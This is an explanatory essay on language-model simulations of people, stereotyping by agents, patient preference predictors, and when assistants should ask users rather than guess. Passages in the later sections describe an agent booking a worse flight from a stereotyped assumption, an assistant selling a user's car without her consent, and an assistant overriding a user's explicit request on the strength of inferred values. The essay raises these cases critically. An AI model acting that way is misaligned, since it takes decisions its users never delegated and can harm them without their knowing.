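Peng and colleagues describe this as representation bias and link it to earlier evidence that language models' training text over-represents certain groups. But accuracy is also higher for anyone whose answers are close to the item mean, whether or not the model represents that person well, and political moderates may give more moderate answers. Some people may also answer less consistently than others, which would limit the accuracy of any twin. Calculating the item-mean baseline and retest consistency separately for each group would show how much of the gap comes from the language model.

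The evidence on rare combinations of characteristics is unclear. Supporters of synthetic surveys often suggest using them for groups that are hard to reach. Shor and colleagues argue that models perform substantially worse for such groups, such as Black Republicans, but their detailed results for GPT-3.5 are mixed.

| Respondents | Number | Average error, in points | Questions with the right majority |
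|---|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 24 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 15 of 30 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 27 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 27 of 30 |

The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for Republicans in general, but the simulated majority matched the real one on only half of the questions, no better than chance. Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided, because a smaller error is then enough to put the simulated majority on the wrong side.

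The real survey is also imprecise for such a small group. With 121 respondents, the standard error of a support level near 50 percent is about 4.5 percentage points, so part of the measured error may come from the human sample. Synthetic respondents are therefore hardest to check for the groups where supporters expect them to be most useful.

The order in which a prompt lists facts about people can also affect a model's predictions. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents, with the same wording, in 100 random orders. Simulated support for one proposal on abortion ranged from 21 to 41 percent. If a difference between groups depends on whether the prompt lists party before or after race, it is not evidence about the groups themselves.

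### Does information from the person reduce stereotyping?

The best counter-evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who simulated people using their interviews and survey answers. Besides individual accuracy, they measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had found in simulations built from demographic facts. For each distortion, they calculated how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and the real participants the richer simulations closed.

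Three of the measures are directly relevant to stereotyping. One is ideological sorting, the average strength of the correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology. This correlation is too high when a model infers most of a person's views from a political label.

| Distortion | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Attitudes follow ideology too closely | 60% |
| Attitudes vary too much along a single dimension | 64% |
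| Answers vary too little between people | 57% |

Suppose the average correlation between attitudes and ideology is 0.2 among real people and 0.4 in the demographic simulations. Closing 60 percent of the gap would lower the simulated correlation to 0.28, so people's views would still appear more predictable from their ideology than they are. Across all eight distortions, the richer simulations closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap. A model that the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions closed 69.3 percent.

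Much of the stereotyping in simulations therefore comes from giving the model little besides demographics to use. However, the Columbia twins also had long records and gained much less from them, so the information probably has to be relevant to the question. These measures also describe the whole sample, so they could hide large errors for a small group.

### What happens when an agent acts or an assistant replies?

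All the studies above compare simulated survey answers with real ones. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead examined everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The study compared demographic groups that differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. For each group, a language model wrote 20 personas with different names, backgrounds, personalities and preferences. An agent using GPT-5.4 then chose between two actions as each persona. The researchers excluded scenarios whose wording hinted at which trait they were testing.

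The team looked for scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly and found 506, covering every major category of daily activity in a national time-use survey. Native American and Pacific Islander personas, for instance, often chose informal channels, such as texting a childcare provider instead of using an online portal. Across 20 such scenarios, they chose the formal option 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for White, Black and Asian personas.

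The researchers searched deliberately for such differences, so the figure of 506 does not measure how common they are. They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic characteristic, and could replace a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant difference. With four attempts at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce a significant result in up to 18.5 percent of the combinations (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 150. Chance therefore cannot explain most of the 506, but it may explain some of them.

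The study shows that the agents treated groups differently, but it has no human choices for comparison, so it can't show whether the agents exaggerated a real difference or invented one. The stereotype could have entered when the model wrote the personas or when the agents chose for them.

Unanimous choices are more revealing. If 70 percent of a group's real members would choose an action, the probability that 20 members picked at random all choose it is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Even if 90 percent would choose it, the probability is only about 12 percent. When all 20 personas in a group make the same choice, the agent is probably portraying the group as close to uniform, and few everyday choices are that one-sided in any large group.

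People asked to look for stereotypes can miss familiar ones because they match what those people already believe. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs of these cases and asked which one more urgently needed review. Participants prioritized cases in which a whole group had chosen unanimously, but they often judged a difference by whether it seemed plausible. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic.

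There is less evidence on assistants that serve real users. Alexander and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots tailored their answers and recommendations to the identity they attributed to a user. They also cite work showing that models trained to express neutral views still associated names and dialects with stereotypes. These findings make stereotyping by assistants plausible, but a reply that changes with a user's identity is not necessarily stereotyped. A user who mentions being 70 may welcome different advice about vaccinations. The assistant would be stereotyping if it also assumed, without any sign from the user, that they wanted simpler explanations.

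Survey simulations are easier to check than assistants, because researchers can compare each simulated answer with what the person really said. A comparable test of an assistant would ask users to choose between two replies to their own request, one written with a cue about their demographic group and one without it. Their choices would show whether the cue helped overall, and the choices of people who differ from their group's average would show whether it made the replies worse for them.

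Such a test is harder to run on agents that act for their users, because the user may never see the rejected option. Alexander and colleagues describe a travel agent that books a flight with two stops instead of a direct one because of a stereotyped assumption about what the user is willing to pay. A user who gets a reply that is too long can ask for a shorter one, but this traveler may not find out that there was a direct flight.

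## Is it acceptable to act on a statistical guess about what someone wants?

Acting on a statistical guess is easiest to defend when someone has to decide, the person concerned can't, and nobody else can guess better. Doctors face this situation when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. Medical ethicists have argued for nearly two decades about whether a statistical model should help choose such a patient's treatment. Their arguments apply only partly to AI assistants, because an assistant can usually ask its users what they want.

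### How well do relatives guess?

If a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that the answer should determine the treatment). Statistics can help only with the factual question.

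In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates predicted the answers. Across 151 situations and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't make their predictions more accurate.

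The same researchers then compared surrogates with a crude rule that uses no information about the patient (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007). The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and don't want it otherwise. In the situations that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent.

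This rule works like the most-common-answer baseline in surveys, and people who knew the patient well did no better than the rule. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a similar result from a study of stroke treatment, in which 200 patients and their surrogates answered questions about four choices. The last column of the table shows how often always guessing the patients' most common answer would have been right.

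| Choice after a stroke | Surrogate was right | Most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial that adapts to early results | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates' average accuracy of 76.5 percent overstates how well they could predict an individual patient's choices, because it comes from questions on which most patients agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. The surrogates knew which treatments were popular but could barely predict which patients would refuse them.

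### Rid and Wendler's predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate how likely a particular patient is to want a particular treatment. To build it, researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, religion, health and values.

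*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also be a weak default, which doctors follow unless a relative objects, or a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

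The argument for the predictor is that it could be useful without being very accurate. Someone has to decide, relatives misjudge what the patient wants about a third of the time, and many of them find the decision distressing. Some patients have no relatives to ask.

Researchers in Switzerland have since built a working version. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used data hospitals are likely to hold, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent. That figure alone doesn't show how well the models distinguished between people with different preferences, because always predicting the most common answer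 might have been nearly as accurate.

### The patient's own reasons

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his situation, that is strong evidence that he would refuse too, but his ancestry and his degree are not reasons he would give for refusing. He might dread depending on others, or he might be among the 10 percent whose faith leads them to accept treatment.

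The philosopher Stephen John objects to using statistical evidence about what a patient would want. On a strong version of his view, a decision made for a patient should take into account only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have considered. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. Doctors accept a daughter's report that her father said last week he would refuse antibiotics, even if she doesn't know his reasons.

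The reply shows that a surrogate doesn't need to know the patient's reasons, but not that the statistic is as good as the daughter's report. If her father had wanted antibiotics, he would probably have said so, and her report would have been different. The prediction would not have changed, because his age, ancestry and education would have been the same. So a narrower objection remains: group data can't show whether this patient disagrees with his group.

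That is a reason to prefer evidence from the patient whenever there is any. But doctors still have to do something when there is none, so it isn't a reason to ignore group data in those cases. A hospital that treats every such patient is also acting on a guess, and if the 90 percent figure is right, that guess is wrong for nine out of ten of them.

The philosopher Jakob Mainz raises a separate objection, that patients can have preferences about how other people work out what they want. Someone might resent a decision based on their demographic group even if it was correct. Earp and colleagues accept this and suggest letting people decline in advance, though this protects only those who do so.

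### A model trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor, the P4, to answer the complaint about group data. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what the patient would want.

One example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Group data might show that most women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

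Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this proposal faces a dilemma. If the woman wrote about her views on life support, her family can read them directly, along with the date and context, which fine-tuning discards. If she didn't, the model will still answer, but from patterns in the general population. For instance, it might have learned a correlation between refusing life support and ordering Chinese food or watching horror films. Such a prediction uses data about her but not her values, so it has the same fault as the group-based predictor. It is also harder to recognize as a group-based guess, because it may imitate her style.

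Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements in the patient's records and show them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. This keeps the evidence visible, but relatives and doctors would still have to weigh it, and their judgment was the original problem. The dilemma is also less clear-cut when a patient left hundreds of remarks about independence, hospitals and family, none of them decisive. A model might weigh these better than a tired relative, though nobody has shown that it does.

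A swap test could show whether a particular personalized patient preference predictor (P4) relies on the patient's own writing or guesses from the population. If training it on someone else's writing doesn't make its predictions for the patient worse, it is guessing from the population.

The accuracy of a P4 is still unknown. Replying to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite the interview-based simulations by Park's team and write that about 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 percent was measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The simulations matched people's answers exactly roughly 68 percent of the time, which is also the figure for surrogates. Those two 68 percent figures aren't comparable, because many of the survey questions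 had more than two options. Marchegiani adds that Park's team put the interview in the model's prompt, whereas a P4 would rely on fine-tuning.

Even a perfect P4 could not reach 100 percent accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unexpectedly. Researchers also can't check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient wants now, so they have to rely on judgments people made about hypothetical situations while they were well.

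Other critics worry less about accuracy than about how a prediction would affect the people around the patient. Relatives who disagree with the model may feel they have to prove it wrong. Some critics would rather spend the money on helping people write advance directives (instructions for future treatment). Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and that families could choose not to use a personalized patient preference predictor (P4).

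### What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

The dispute over the two predictors assumes that a decision can either treat someone as an individual or fail to. Philosophers who study discrimination define treating someone as an individual in several ways, and these definitions permit different forms of personalization.

The simplest restriction on statistical guesses about what someone wants, a ban on using group data, would rule out almost everything except following explicit instructions. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued against such a ban in 2011 because evidence about one person also depends on generalizations. If Ana has chosen short replies ten times, an assistant can infer that she'll want another only because people's past choices usually indicate their later ones. The ban would also rule out a personalized reward model, since it learns most of what it uses from other users.

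Lippert-Rasmussen's alternative is to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, someone who uses group data can still treat a person as an individual, unless they rely on it alone when better evidence is at hand.

Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, where such evidence is available and relevant. It also means not judging them in a way that denies their ability to choose for themselves. Predicting that a user will want simple explanations because she is 70 could fail the second requirement even if the statistic is correct.

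| Form of personalization | No group data | All relevant evidence | Weight to the person's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an explicit instruction | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Using an age-based default for a new user | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted, unless it demeans the user |
| Keeping that default after the user repeatedly chooses otherwise | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
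| Shrinking an estimate about a user toward the average | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted, if the user's choices still count enough |
| Ignoring the user's age and using only past choices | Permitted only without data from other users | Not permitted if age would improve the prediction | Permitted |

The last row shows where Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson disagree. A developer who deletes demographic data to prevent stereotyping makes the assistant's evidence less complete, but doesn't disregard anything the user has chosen. Eidelson's account seems better for an assistant because it explains why ignoring a user's repeated requests is worse than ignoring how fast she types, even if both predict her preferences equally well.

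How much weight is reasonable depends on how much the members of a group differ. Suppose that members of a user's group choose brief replies 60 percent of the time on average, and that the user has chosen long replies in all five of her comparisons so far. A standard way to combine the two is

estimated chance of choosing a brief reply = (0.6*m* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*),

where *k* is the number of brief replies she chose, *n* is the number of comparisons, and *m* is larger when the group's members are more alike. If *m* is 5, the estimate falls to 30 percent and the assistant switches to long replies. If *m* is 50, it falls only to 55 percent and the assistant keeps sending brief ones. A system that portrays a group as more uniform than it is, as synthetic respondents often do, will therefore give too little weight to what its members choose.

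### How do people feel about being modeled?

People's attitudes seem to depend on what the model is used for. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported using models that predict a patient's preferences. They wanted surrogates to decide how to use the predictions, and they worried that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

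Survey participants are wary of digital twins, AI models trained to answer in their place. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), 88 online workers answered questions to train twins of themselves, then tested how well the twins could answer for them. Both the workers and researchers who might use such twins stressed transparency, ethical use of data and workers' control. Prolific's *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism* (November 2026) reports that participants want ownership, control and a share of the earnings from twins built with their data.

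Prolific has a commercial interest in this result because it supplies human participants to researchers, including those who took part in digital-twin research, and would lose business if simulations replaced them. Its participants would also lose income. They may also be unrepresentative of the public. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one.

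Shoppers gave similar answers in a survey by First Insight, a retail technology company that also has a stake in how retailers collect feedback. According to Chain Store Age, 69 percent said they would trust a retailer less if it used digital twins instead of feedback from actual customers. And 58 percent said that if a brand used their personal data to build a twin, they would be less likely to recommend it or would warn others not to buy from it.

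None of these surveys covered an assistant that adapts to its own user. Demands for a share of earnings make sense when a company sells a twin's answers, but less sense when the prediction is used to help the person it describes. The demand for control applies in both cases.

### When the person can answer

In medicine, the argument for predicting a patient's preferences is that the patient can't answer and a relative would otherwise have to guess. An assistant's user can usually answer, so the alternative to a prediction is the user's own decision.

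Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order of priority in medicine. A competent patient's present decision comes first, then wishes the patient stated earlier, then inferences about what the patient would want, and finally the patient's best interests. Both kinds of predictor belong at the third level. An assistant that relies on a prediction when it could ask is using the third level when the user's present decision is available.

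One reason for this order is that a stated wish is better evidence than an inference. Better models could weaken this reason, since in principle a model can predict people's usual answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do. The other reason doesn't depend on accuracy. Funer and Hempeler take it from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is an act of choosing as well as evidence of what someone would choose. If an assistant correctly predicts that Ana would accept an offer for her car and sells it without asking, she gets the outcome she would have chosen but hasn't agreed to the sale.

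Ana could also have told the assistant to sell the car to anyone whose offer she would probably accept. The assistant would then make the same prediction, but it would be carrying out her decision. Most people would probably delegate small matters, such as the length of a reply, because answering constant questions is a nuisance. Acting on a prediction is therefore easiest to defend when users have delegated the decision or would rather not be asked, and when they can easily reverse the result.

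The weak default applies most naturally to assistants among the roles that Rid and Wendler considered. Under a weak default, the assistant acts on its best guess until the user objects. A strong default doesn't apply, because users who can speak for themselves shouldn't need a compelling reason to reject a guess about what they want.

The aim of the prediction raises a similar problem. In their answer to critics, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which may not be the one the patient would choose. For example, doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs just because a morbid fear of needles would have led the patient to refuse them. This is a reasonable way to interpret incomplete evidence about an unconscious patient. But an assistant with the same aim could overrule a user's explicit request, on the ground that its model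 reflects her values better than the request does.

Predictions can also help people make their own choices. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could fill in a draft of an advance directive while the person is still able to correct it. An assistant could likewise show its user a list of inferred preferences to approve or change. It could then treat the approved preferences as instructions rather than guesses, provided the user had considered each one.

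The closest parallel to the incapacitated patient is a user whom an agent can't reach in time, for instance because an offer expires while the user is asleep. Even then, the agent could have asked for instructions beforehand, and the user will wake up and see what it did. If the agent can hold the offer open or choose something the user can cancel in the morning, it has much less need to rely on the guess.

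## What should an assistant do when it knows little about its user's preferences?

An assistant with little evidence about a user should start from what most people want and depart from it only as far as the evidence justifies. It should ask a question when a mistake would be worse for the user than having to answer. Both rules amount to short calculations, and both fail if the assistant underestimates how often it is wrong.

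### How far should an assistant trust its estimate?

Let *d* be a user's true deviation from the average preference and *e* the assistant's estimate of it. Suppose that both average zero across users, that both have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. If the assistant multiplies its estimate by *b* before acting on it, the formula used earlier to compare a system with the item-mean baseline gives an expected squared error of

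E[(*d* − *be*)²] = 1 − 2*b*ρ + *b*².

The error is 2 − 2ρ if the assistant acts on the raw estimate (*b* = 1) and 1 if it serves everyone the average (*b* = 0). The error is smallest, at 1 − ρ², when *b* equals ρ. Multiplying the estimate by ρ is a form of shrinkage, because it moves an unreliable estimate most of the way back to the population average.

| Correlation ρ | Raw estimate | Average for everyone | Shrunken estimate |
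|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |

Personalization without shrinkage is therefore worse than none unless the correlation exceeds 0.5. The digital twins in the Columbia study reached only about 0.2. If an assistant with that correlation estimates that a user wants replies 200 words shorter than average, it should shorten them by 40 words. The squared error is then only 4 percent lower than with no personalization, so shrinkage at this level mainly prevents harm.

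Developers can estimate ρ by comparing past predictions with what users later chose. They need a separate estimate for each kind of preference, because an assistant may predict reply length well and humor badly. If they are unsure, too much shrinkage is safer than too little. Any *b* between 0 and 2ρ gives better predictions than the average, so an adjustment that is too small still helps a little, while one more than twice the right size is worse than no adjustment.

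Some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to use a table. Suppose the average user prefers prose to tables by 0.5 points, and the raw estimate puts one user 2 points further toward tables, so that it favors tables by 1.5 points. With ρ at 0.2, the 2 points shrink to 0.4, and the adjusted estimate still favors prose by 0.1. For choices like this, shrinkage determines how much evidence the assistant needs before it departs from the default.

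For a new user, the right value of *b* may be close to zero. Eldagla and colleagues fitted reward models to up to 50 of a new user's choices, and the models still did no better than the shared default.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a wrong guess inconveniences a user five times as much as answering a question. The assistant should then ask whenever its guess has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If 60 percent of the user's group want brief replies, guessing "brief" has a 40 percent chance of error, so the assistant should ask. But if it wrongly estimates that 90 percent want brief replies, it calculates only a 10 percent chance of error and guesses. The expected inconvenience of that guess is actually twice that of asking. Models that overestimate how far a group agrees will therefore ask too rarely, as well as guess badly.

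Whether the assistant should guess or ask depends on how serious a wrong guess would be. A 10 percent chance of error is acceptable when choosing the length of a reply, but the assistant should ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket because the expected loss is higher. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should similarly weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually attempt the task anyway, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. The rules' examples of mistakes that are hard to undo include sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

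Whether to ask also depends on how reliable the answer is and how often the assistant can use it. People don't always give the answer that reflects what they usually want. If their answers do so only 80 percent of the time, asking lowers the chance of error from 40 to 20 percent, and this gain of 0.2 only offsets the burden of the question. But an answer can be useful more than once. If the assistant has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a lasting preference, guessing loses 0.1 per reply on average, so a single reliable answer makes up for the question after two replies.

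Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For every candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one and works out how good its best action would then be. The value of the question is

expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of the question.

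The model asks the question with the highest value, or acts if no question has a positive value. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But no real users answered the questions. The probabilities also came from the language model itself, so an overconfident model would ask too few questions even if it applied the rule correctly.

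An assistant should choose questions by how much the answer would improve its response, rather than by how much the answer would reveal. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, a question about the table is more useful than one about the food, even if the two answers are equally hard to predict. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares, in its experiments, a model that maximizes the value of the answer with one that maximizes the information in it.

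The downside of asking a question also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits for an answer.

### Reward models that include uncertainty

To use these rules, an assistant needs realistic probabilities. A standard reward model's score gives no indication of how much evidence about the user lies behind it. VRF, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that estimates a range of plausible preferences for each user, also calculates how wide that range should be. If *σ<sub>i</sub>*² is the variance of the estimate from one recorded choice, the combined variance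 is

*σ<sub>u</sub>*² = 1 / Σ (1/*σ<sub>i</sub>*²).

Two choices with variances of 0.1 and 0.5 give a combined variance of 1/12, or 0.083, so the range narrows as choices accumulate.

VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the preference patterns it attributes to a user disagree about a pair of replies. Iris, the invented user from the discussion of reward models, put a weight of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on warmth. Reply A was 2 points ahead of reply B on detail and 1 point behind on warmth. The weighted average of these differences is *μ* = 1.4, and their weighted variance is *σ*² = 1.44. VRF calculates the probability that she chooses A as

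σ(*μ* / √(1 + π*σ*²/8)),

where the σ in front of the parentheses is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. This gives 75 percent, compared with 80 percent without the correction. The chance of error rises from just under 0.20 to 0.25, so with a question that costs 0.2, the assistant would now ask Iris instead of guessing.

VRF's predicted probabilities were more realistic than a non-personalized model's on some data from real people. On PRISM, they differed from how often people made those choices by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the non-personalized model. On the Reddit summaries, VRF reduced the average gap from 13.5 to 7.6 points when each user had supplied 100 training choices, but increased it slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. Because the comparison model was not personalized, part of the improvement may have come from VRF making less confident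 predictions for everyone, rather than from identifying the users whose preferences were uncertain.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates a range for how a user trades one quality against another. In simulations, ranges designed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so 88.9 percent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 percent after 25. The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, which real users may not. Even with these simulated users, the ranges showed little sign of narrowing between 10 and 25 comparisons, so ranges can be well calibrated and still narrow slowly as comparisons are added.

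### Choosing the most informative comparison

An assistant can learn a user's preferences faster by choosing which replies to show. If it is sure that Iris likes detail but unsure whether she likes warmth, it will learn more from her choice between two equally detailed replies that differ in warmth than between two that differ in detail. *T-POP* (2025) applies this idea by exploring where the reward model is uncertain about the user's preferences, not simply where the language model could produce varied text. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes related work that picks pairs of replies based on how uncertain the difference in their rewards is.

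An assistant that selects which pairs of replies to show could need far fewer choices from the user. In the earlier example about formality, only 45 of a user's 225 choices were useful, and such an assistant could collect those 45 directly. But it would have to show the user some replies it doesn't expect to be the best, and 45 comparisons is still far more than most people would agree to make for one preference.

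### Do clarifying questions help real people?

An experiment by Pranav and colleagues is among the best evidence that models can learn to ask useful questions. They took long descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. A language model, Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and training rewarded it for each missing detail it recovered. When allowed one question per missing detail, the model recovered 27.7 percent of the details before training and 78.2 percent afterward. Without any questions, it recovered 14.8 percent before training and 13.6 percent afterward, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

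The team then tested both versions on 76 people in 456 sessions, following a plan registered in advance. Each participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. The trained version produced significantly closer images, with fewer questions and less total time. The time matters because fewer questions don't always mean less effort. In the simulations, the trained version's questions were 22 to 37 words longer.

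The participants had the picture they were trying to match in front of them, so they could look up every answer. Someone who wants a birthday card or a career plan may not have decided on the details and may make up an answer when asked. The task also measured what a person wanted on one occasion, not a lasting preference. When the model could choose how many questions to ask simulated users, it asked too few, and recovery fell by about 7 to 13 points.

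Data from other people can help an assistant decide what to ask a user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trained an assistant on simulated people and tested it on real ones, who preferred its personalized reply to a non-personalized one in 62 percent of comparisons. They also tended to prefer replies that left them in control, for instance by asking before acting. The study concludes that population data can show how people's preferences differ, such as in timing and communication style, but not what a given user prefers in each case.

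Waiting for users to explain what they want is less promising. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that assistants' success rates were often near 100 percent when simulated users volunteered comments about their preferences, but much lower when the users only answered questions. The study notes that real users rarely keep up that level of engagement.

### Profiles that users can read and correct

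A stored profile saves users from answering the same question again. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) found that users of AI research tools disliked clarifying questions because they had to restate their needs for every request. The paper's system, MyScholarQA, reads papers that a researcher selects and writes a profile of the researcher's knowledge, style and opinions, with a citation for each statement. The user can edit the statements or switch them off. For each request, the system also proposes ways to tailor its report, and the user can accept, change or reject them.

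Twenty-one computer scientists tried the system in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73 percent of what it produced. The most common error in the profiles was describing someone's field in the wrong terms. The next most common was claiming that something applied to the person in general when it fitted only some of their papers. This second error is a failure to shrink toward the average, because it treats a few observations as a fixed trait. Some profiles also presented a convention of the whole field as a personal habit.

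Correcting a profile takes effort, however: participants spent about 45 minutes reviewing theirs while thinking aloud, far longer than most people would spend on an assistant's settings. The 73 percent satisfaction rate also doesn't show that the profiles were specific to their owners, since nobody rated a profile written for someone else. In an earlier trial with five people, participants liked the personalized and generic proposals about equally often.

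If users can see the list of statements in their profile, they have a chance to find stereotypes and delete them. While checking profiles of artificial users, the researchers found one that described the user as probably not a native English speaker, based on awkward phrasing. An assistant that used this profile without showing it might simplify its language, and the user would never learn why.

A sensible profile would record the source and date of each statement. "Asked for metric units in March" is more useful than "prefers metric units", because the user can judge whether it still applies and the assistant can give it less weight as it ages. Recording the source also separates requests from guesses, so the assistant can follow the requests and adjust only its guesses toward the average user's preferences.

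### Stored preferences in the wrong place

An accurate preference can still make a reply worse if it is irrelevant to the request. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using records of real users' past behavior such as movie tags, product ratings and headlines. A language model received some of a user's records and had to reproduce what that user did next. With five records, its output was worse than with none in 23.2 percent of cases. With ten, this rose to 31.7 percent, and average quality fell slightly.

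The researchers' remedy is a small model that adds records to a user's profile one at a time and can stop at any point, including before the first. It scored higher than eight other selection methods while using shorter profiles. When the researchers forced it to add three more records after it had stopped, the additions helped in 9.9 percent of cases and hurt in 35.9 percent.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 1,000 test cases adapted from conversations with a Chinese assistant. Each case included a profile of the user's age group, region, education, device type and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered each case with and without the profile. A reward model trained on real users' choices preferred the answer written with the profile in only 45.2 percent of comparisons.

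The profile was most useful when the assistant had no other information about the user. The judge preferred the profile-based answer 50.2 percent of the time at the start of a conversation and 41.2 percent when there were earlier messages. The rate also differed by subject, at 49.1 percent for travel and 37.8 percent for law. Most of the assistants tended to give shorter answers when they received a profile, and those that shortened their answers more did worse. Shortening answers for everyone does little to personalize them. The judge was a model, so these percentages reflect its verdicts rather than those of users.

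Real participants have also reported mixed effects. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people rated an assistant that adapted to their expertise as more helpful than a standard one (3.08 vs. 2.84) but harder to understand (3.46 vs. 3.61), possibly because it wrote more. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared generic workplace messages with ones based on an AI-inferred profile. They generally liked messages that sounded like them, but for routine matters such as a last-minute schedule change, neutral wording was often good enough and safer.

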